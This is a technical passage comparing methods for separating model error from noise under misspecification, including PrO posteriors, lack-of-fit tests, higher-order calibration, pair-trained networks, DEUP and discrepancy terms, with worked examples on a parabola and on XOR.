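The predicted mean of a mixture of straight lines is E_Q[a] + E_Q[b]x, which is also a straight line. No mixture can therefore reproduce the parabola, so convex recovery fails. If the score were the squared error of the mean alone, the misspecification would be trivial and averaging could not improve on the flat line at 1/3.

Under log-loss, averaging can improve a forecast by changing its shape. The table compares three choices of Q, all with the noise variance fixed at its true value of 0.01. One uses flat lines whose heights are normally distributed with mean 1/3 and variance 0.089. Another uses the tangents to the parabola at points spread evenly from −1 to 1.

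| Distribution over lines | Expected log-loss (nats) | Mean squared error of the predicted mean | Average epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single line | 3.56 | 0.089 | 0 |
| Flat lines at different heights | 0.26 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Tangents to the parabola | 0.16 | 0.533 | 0.533 |

On average, the flat lines give the right division, 0.01 of noise and 0.089 of model error. The model error is now in the epistemic estimate. But the spread is the same at every input, so it does not show where the line is wrong.

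The tangents have a lower log-loss than the single line but a worse predicted mean, so someone who uses only the mean would do better with the line. At each x, many of the tangents pass just below the parabola, so the most likely outcome under the forecast is within 0.1 of the true curve. The rest pass further below, which pulls the predicted mean down to −1/3 at every x. The tangents need not be the best mixture, but they show that a lower log-loss can come with a larger bias.

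The attribution of error is also less reliable if the model can adjust its noise variance. A single flat line with variance 0.099 gives the same forecast as the flat lines at different heights, so no score can distinguish them. Nearly all the uncertainty counts as noise with the single line, but as epistemic with the lines at different heights. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, and they rely on the penalty term to choose between solutions, so the division between noise and epistemic uncertainty depends on the prior.

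### Mixtures of logistic regressions on XOR

At any one input, a mixture's probability for the correct label is an average of its members' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the best member's. Over a set of inputs, however, the mixture can do better than any single member. For example, the four near-certain regressions from the discussion of SafeBayes are each wrong about a different one of the four inputs, so an equal mixture of them gives the correct label a probability of about 3/4 at every input.

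In a logistic regression without an interaction term, the log-odds of the correct labels at the four inputs add up to zero. The model can give three of the correct labels probabilities near 1 only by giving the fourth a probability near 0, so the four probabilities add up to less than 3. Any mixture of these models therefore gives the correct label an average probability below 3/4 across the four inputs, and its log-loss is above 0.415 bits.

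The optimum lies at infinitely large weights, where the penalty from a normal prior is infinite. But the penalty for any finite weights is fixed while λₙ keeps growing, so the PrO posterior gets arbitrarily close to the optimum as data accumulate.

Of the two examples, this one shows the remedy's clearest success. Each regression in the mixture is nearly certain, so the aleatoric estimate goes to zero, which is the true noise level. The epistemic estimate approaches 0.81 bits instead of vanishing as under ordinary Bayes. The forecasts remain miscalibrated, because the label they give a probability of 3/4 occurs every time.

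*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* guarantees calibration only under convex recovery. In that case, with log-loss, a region to which the forecast assigns 95% probability contains 95% of outcomes on average in the limit. In the redshift problem, where exact recovery is doubtful, the PrO forecast still had much better coverage than ordinary Bayes.

### Ignorance or variety

The posterior can stay spread out even when nothing remains to be learned. In Lai and colleagues' Gaussian example, the total variance of 4 could all be unpredictable noise, but the predictive posterior puts 3 of the 4 units into disagreement about θ, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. The assumed noise level was wrong, but correcting it would not make any outcome easier to predict.

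Lai and colleagues interpret the spread as variation in the population, where θ differs from case to case and Q estimates its distribution. This suits one of their applications, which infers the shapes of protein molecules from noisy microscope images. On simulated images of molecules that differed in how far they had opened, ordinary Bayes settled on a single shape, whereas their method recovered the distribution of shapes. More images make the estimate of that distribution more precise but do not make the distribution narrower, because its width reflects differences among the molecules rather than uncertainty about them.

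The same reading can mislead when the model's curve has the wrong shape. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* fits a logistic regression to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, with distance as the only input. The ordinary posterior concentrates on one curve. The PrO posterior for the effect of distance has two peaks, and the paper suggests that there may be two groups of golfers. Lai and colleagues fitted a second model, based on the geometry of a putt, to the same data. This model fitted well without any groups, and its predictive posterior concentrated. The spread under logistic regression was a useful sign that the model was wrong, but it didn't show why.

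A classification example in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* shows that the method can report irreducible noise as epistemic uncertainty. Two inputs range from −2 to 2. The label is always 0 if the first is negative and the second positive, always 1 if the signs are reversed, and a fair coin flip if the signs agree. No single logistic regression can match these probabilities, but an average of two nearly certain ones can. One uses only the sign of the first input and the other only the sign of the second, so their predictions disagree only where the labels are random. There, the aleatoric estimate is near zero and the epistemic estimate is near 1 bit, the reverse of the truth. A system that collects data where the epistemic estimate is high would keep collecting these random labels.

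This can happen even when the model is correct. Take a fair coin and a uniform prior over its bias. The prior already gives heads a probability of one half, which is the best possible forecast, and staying at the prior incurs no penalty. The PrO posterior therefore remains close to uniform however many tosses arrive. Its estimates stay near 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, whereas under ordinary Bayes the aleatoric estimate correctly approaches the full bit. The results showing that the posterior concentrates when the model is correct assume that only one Q gives the best forecast. Lai and colleagues expect this assumption to hold typically for correct models, but it fails for the coin because every Q with an average bias of one half gives the same forecast.

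Tossing many coins once each cannot show whether all of them are fair or half always land heads and the rest always tails, but tossing the same coin twice can.

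## Data and tests that separate model error from noise

Most data sets contain one outcome per input. A function that passes through every observation fits such data without noise, but a smoother function with noise added may fit them too, so the fit alone cannot show which description is right. Repeating a measurement at the same input can separate model error from noise, because the model error stays the same each time while the noise varies.

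### Why one outcome per input is not enough

When inputs vary continuously, no input occurs twice, so we never see whether the same input would get a different label the second time. Labels drawn by flipping a fair coin at each observation therefore look the same as labels that someone fixed in advance by flipping a coin once for each possible input, although the first process is all noise and the second has none.

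Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, applies this to confidence intervals for the probability of label 1. A procedure that is valid for every distribution has to allow for both processes. If the labels are fair coin flips, its 95% intervals must therefore have an average length of at least 0.95, almost the whole range from 0 to 1, regardless of the sample size.

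Shorter intervals require an assumption, usually that the mean changes smoothly with the input. Suppose we measure the parabola once at each of 100 evenly spaced inputs. Half the average squared difference between neighbouring outcomes is then about 0.0103, close to the true noise variance of 0.01, because x² hardly changes from one input to the next. If the mean jumped up and down between neighbours, the same calculation would include those jumps in the noise estimate. With dozens of input variables, even the nearest neighbours are usually far apart, so the mean would have to be much smoother for this method to work.

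One can also assume that the outcomes come from a known family of distributions. *Second Order Calibration* (2015) uses this assumption to estimate how much the true rates differ among items with the same predicted rate. For example, the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so any extra variance must come from differences in the true rates. This does not help with binary labels, because their variance depends only on the overall frequency of label 1, whether or not the probabilities differ between items.

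### Repeated outcomes and the lack-of-fit test

Let y₁ and y₂ be independent outcomes at the same input x, with true mean μ(x) and noise variance σ²(x). If f(x) is a prediction made without using them, the product of its two errors averages to the squared model error alone, because independent noise cancels:

E[(y₁ − f(x))(y₂ − f(x))] = (f(x) − μ(x))²

For the flat line at 1/3, this product averages 0.089 over all inputs, whereas the squared error of a single outcome averages 0.099 because it includes the noise.

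Statisticians have long used repeats in the lack-of-fit test. Suppose there are m outcomes at each of J inputs, and let ȳⱼ be the average outcome at input xⱼ. After fitting a model f̂ with p parameters for the mean, one can split each residual into the outcome's distance from ȳⱼ and the distance from ȳⱼ to the prediction. Squaring and adding up gives

Σ (yᵢⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))² = Σ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)² + m Σ (ȳⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))²

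The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero. The first sum on the right is the pure error, which does not involve the model. Dividing it by its degrees of freedom, J(m − 1), gives a mean square with expected value σ², if the noise variance is the same everywhere. The second sum is the lack of fit, with J − p degrees of freedom. If f* is the best fit to the true means at these inputs, the expected mean square for lack of fit in a linear regression is

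σ² + m Σ (μ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² / (J − p)

If the model is right, both mean squares estimate σ², and with Gaussian noise their ratio follows an F distribution.

For the parabola, take ten outcomes at each of x = −0.9, −0.7, ..., 0.9. The best line is flat at 0.33, the average of x² over these inputs. The average of the ten outcomes at each input has a standard error of 0.1/√10, or about 0.032.

| Inputs | True mean | Best line | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
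|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = ±0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.32 | −10.1 |
| x = ±0.3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | −0.24 | −7.6 |
| x = ±0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −2.5 |
| x = ±0.7 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 5.1 |
| x = ±0.9 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 15.2 |

The squared differences add up to 0.845 over the ten inputs, so the expected mean square for lack of fit is 10 × 0.845/8 + 0.01, or about 1.07, compared with 0.01 for pure error. The ratio is about 107, whereas a correct model would give a ratio above 2.04 only 5% of the time. An ordinary fit to the same 100 outcomes would estimate a noise variance of about 0.096. Even two outcomes per input would be enough to detect the lack of fit, with expected mean squares of 0.22 and 0.01.

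The test detects the error, and the averages show its location and direction. Plotting the averages also suggests a correction, because they form a curve. But the test needs more distinct inputs than the model has parameters for the mean. The design with every measurement at x = −1 or x = 1 leaves 2 − 2 = 0 degrees of freedom, so no number of repeats at those two points could reveal the parabola.

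XOR has only four possible inputs, so an ordinary data set already contains many repeats. Among 100 examples, each input occurs about 25 times, always with the same label. These matching labels show that there is no noise, but the logistic regression's posterior does not reflect this.

Repeats are rarer when there are many possible inputs. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies outcomes in a known bounded range and inputs that take about M different values. With n observations, valid intervals for the mean can shrink towards zero width only if M is much smaller than n². M can exceed n because some inputs still repeat by chance. For example, 1,000 observations spread over 100,000 equally likely inputs contain about five matching pairs. Lee and Barber's interval has the same width everywhere, except where the limits of the range cut it off, so it measures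 the error but doesn't show at which inputs the error occurs.

Using repeats to separate model error from noise assumes that the repeats differ only by noise. Shahmoradi (2018), in *Multilevel Bayesian Parameter Estimation in the Presence of Model Inadequacy*, objects that no two experiments are identical, because nobody knows every detail of the conditions. The effect of an unrecorded condition counts as noise if the condition changes between repeats. If the condition stays fixed, as when someone takes ten readings from one blood sample, its effect counts as lack of fit even if the model is right about the average patient.

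### Several labels per input

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated labels to provide a guarantee for a classifier's uncertainty estimates. In its example, a model gives many patients a 50% chance of needing a cast, based on their X-ray scans. If every scan is ambiguous, two doctors will disagree on about half of them. If half of the patients clearly need a cast and the other half clearly don't, the doctors will never disagree.

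The guarantee covers any model that predicts a distribution over label probabilities, as a posterior or an ensemble does. The model is higher-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs that receive the same prediction, the predicted distribution matches the distribution of true label probabilities. The aleatoric estimate then equals the group's average true entropy, and the epistemic estimate equals the average KL divergence between each input's true label distribution and the group's average. These equalities hold even if the model class does not contain the truth.

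The logistic regression gives all four XOR inputs a forecast of one half, so they form one group. A higher-order calibrated prediction for this group is an even mixture of the probabilities 0 and 1, with an aleatoric estimate of zero and an epistemic estimate of 1 bit. This prediction correctly counts the error as epistemic but does not fix it, because the averaged forecast is still one half for every input.

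*Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines a much weaker condition with a similar name, epistemic calibration, which compares only the mean of each predicted distribution with the frequency of label 1. One label per input is enough to check this, but the check gives the same result whether the model is certain that the probability of label 1 is 0.5 or splits its belief evenly between probabilities of 0 and 1.

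Ahdritz and colleagues calibrate an existing classifier by grouping inputs according to its forecasts and collecting k labels for each of a set of calibration inputs. The label frequencies at these inputs then serve as the group's predicted distribution. Two labels per input are enough to estimate the Brier entropy of binary labels, 4p(1 − p), because it is twice the rate at which two labels disagree. Ordinary entropy needs more labels. Two flips of a fair coin agree half the time, which makes the estimated entropy zero, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits instead of the true 1 bit. With ten flips, the average is 0.92 bits.

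The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. The average error of the noise estimate was 0.307 with two labels per image, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight networks without this calibration had an error of 0.308, so calibrating with two labels per image gave almost no improvement. The size of these errors is puzzling. The human labels have an average entropy of only 0.17, so estimating zero noise for every image should give an average error of 0.17. Perhaps the published averages count every group of images equally, however few it contains.

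### Training a network on pairs of answers

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict two independent answers to the same question, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second. The first answer doesn't help a network that already has the correct probabilities, so if it improves the second prediction, the network was missing something about the question.

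Let p(y | x) be the predicted probability of answer y, and let p(y | y, x) be its probability as the second answer when the first was also y. The estimated squared error of p(y | x) is

V(y | x) = p(y | x) [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network is calibrated at predicting pairs, V equals the true squared error on average over inputs with the same prediction. If a network can only forecast one half on XOR, the second label always matches the first, so V = ½(1 − ½) = ¼. This equals the true squared error, since the forecast is off by ½ at every input. If the labels are fair coin flips, the first label doesn't help predict the second, so V is zero.

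A real network may not be calibrated for pairs, so for binary labels, Johnson and colleagues rescale V using held-out pairs and the product of errors given above. This gives intervals for the true probability that are valid, on average over inputs, without assumptions about how the labels arise. Barber's limit does not apply because it concerns data with one label per input.

The test data were CIFAR-10H and a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image. The table compares the estimated and actual squared error, summed over the classes.

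| Method | Estimated, original images | Actual, original images | Estimated, harder images | Actual, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder images, while the disagreement among its members stayed the same. The estimate from the network trained on pairs rose with that network's error. Jiménez and colleagues argue that a distribution over forecasts cannot include model error without the ground truth. This result qualifies their argument, because repeated labels provide enough information about the truth to estimate the size of the error.

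In another experiment, a network imitated experts who could see an unsafe patch on a frozen lake, but the network could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, filtering by a similar measure removed every route across the lake and kept the safe routes around it. Both expert routes in each training pair had the same unsafe patch. If the patch had moved between the two routes, the filter would have treated its position as noise.

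### Predicting the error directly

Some outcomes cannot be repeated. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur once per patient. DEUP, the method of Lahlou and colleagues, can still find where a model predicts badly. It trains a second model on held-out examples to predict the first model's loss at each input, then subtracts an estimate of the noise to estimate the excess risk.

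For the line fitted to the parabola, subtracting the true noise variance of 0.01 from the predicted loss gives the squared model error at each input. Subtracting the line's own fitted variance of 0.099 instead gives 0.022 at x = 0, −0.089 at x = ±0.58 and 0.355 at x = ±1. These differences average to zero over all inputs. If the fitted variance can depend on x, the difference is zero at every input. The noise estimate must therefore come from a source other than the misspecified model.

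Lahlou and colleagues describe three ways to handle the noise. If the process is known to have none, as with a deterministic simulation, the noise is zero. If repeated outcomes are available for the same input, their sample variance is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance. Otherwise, one can subtract nothing and treat the predicted loss as an upper bound on the excess risk. The bound still ranks inputs correctly if the noise is about the same at all of them.

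On a noise-free test function with ten inputs, a search guided by DEUP consistently found the maximum in three runs, while a search guided by a Gaussian process's own variance got stuck. Lahlou and colleagues ignored label noise in their image classification experiment. These results support predicting the loss, but the experiments do not test whether DEUP can separate model error from noise.

DEUP detects and locates error but does not correct it, because a squared error has no sign. A second model trained on the signed residuals could correct the predictions, and a discrepancy term does something similar.

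### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new outcomes at the observed inputs, and compares a chosen statistic of the simulated data with its value in the real data. A poorly chosen statistic can miss a wrong model. The size of the residuals shows that the line is wrong if the noise variance is fixed at 0.01, but if the variance is estimated, it grows until the simulated residuals are as large as the real ones. For this reason, the log-likelihood check proposed for choosing a learning rate could not detect the parabola.

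A statistic that depends on the shape of the data can still detect the model error, although the larger noise variance makes the test less sensitive. With 100 evenly spread observations, about 20 have |x| above 0.8, and their average outcome is about 0.81. In data simulated from the fitted line, this average is about 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the observed average is about six standard deviations too high.

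For XOR, the overall share of label 1 and the share when x₁ = 1 do not reveal the model's error, because a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood matches both exactly. The share of label 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ does reveal it, since that share is 100% in the data and about 50% in the simulations. But to choose this statistic, a user must already have thought of the missing interaction.

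Predictive checks can also find errors that the lack-of-fit test misses. In the steering example, the Gaussian model has the correct mean, so it passes the lack-of-fit test. But about 38% of the angles it simulates lie within 0.5 of straight ahead, while almost none of the real ones do.

When each input has only one outcome, a check that finds no pattern does not prove that the remaining variance is noise. Averaging over inputs with |x| above 0.8 treats nearby inputs as repeats, so it cannot detect a mean that varies rapidly within that range.

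### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, add an unknown function for the model error. For the straight line, this gives

y = a + bx + δ(x) + ε

where δ is the discrepancy and ε is the noise. A Gaussian process usually serves as the prior for δ. If this prior favours smooth functions, the posterior for the whole sum a + bx + δ(x) approaches the parabola within the range of the data, and the noise estimate approaches 0.01. The discrepancy term therefore corrects the forecast as well as showing where the line is wrong.

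Separating discrepancy from noise in this way depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the prior instead made the values of δ at different inputs independent, each with variance τ². With one outcome per input, each outcome would have variance τ² + s² around the line, and no amount of data would show how much of that sum was discrepancy and how much was noise. Repeated outcomes at the same input would separate the two, because they share the same δ and therefore have covariance τ².

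Even a smooth δ leaves the line's parameters uncertain. A line at 0 with δ(x) = x² gives the same forecasts as a line at 1/3 with δ(x) = x² − 1/3. This uncertainty doesn't matter for forecasting, but it does if the parameters stand for physical quantities.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied this problem with a simulated machine that loses some of its output to friction, which the model leaves out. Ignoring this discrepancy led to confident but wrong estimates of the machine's efficiency. Adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior helped little. The estimates became reliable only when the prior also included realistic knowledge about the discrepancy's shape.

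### Away from the training inputs

The lack-of-fit test covers only the measured inputs. If the true mean oscillated between the ten inputs above but returned to a straight line at each of them, the test would not detect the error. Predictive checks have the same limitation because they compare simulated and real outcomes only where there are data.

The guarantees based on repeated labels hold only on average, over inputs like those used for calibration. If the XOR group later contains only the combination (0, 1), the even mixture of 0 and 1 no longer describes it. Johnson and colleagues found a related problem in a network trained to make true statements about the digits of π. They measured confidence by the ratio p(y | x) / p(y | y, x), which cannot exceed 1 if the network is calibrated for pairs. For a few malformed statements unlike anything in training, the ratio reached about 10,000.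 They therefore recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

DEUP can include unfamiliar inputs in its training. Lahlou and colleagues repeatedly left some classes of photographs out of the main classifier's training and used the resulting errors to train the second model to predict loss. They then tested it on pictures of house numbers, which neither model had seen. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble. The two methods were equally good at telling the house numbers from ordinary test images. This approach depends on the left-out classes causing errors similar to those on the new inputs.

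A Gaussian process discrepancy returns to its prior far from the data. Suppose the prior has mean zero, variance 0.089, and a correlation length much shorter than 1. At x = 2, the forecast then has a mean of 1/3, the line's value, and a standard deviation of about 0.3. The true mean is 4, about 12 standard deviations away. A discrepancy of the form cx² would extrapolate correctly, but someone who knew to use that form could have included the term in the original model.
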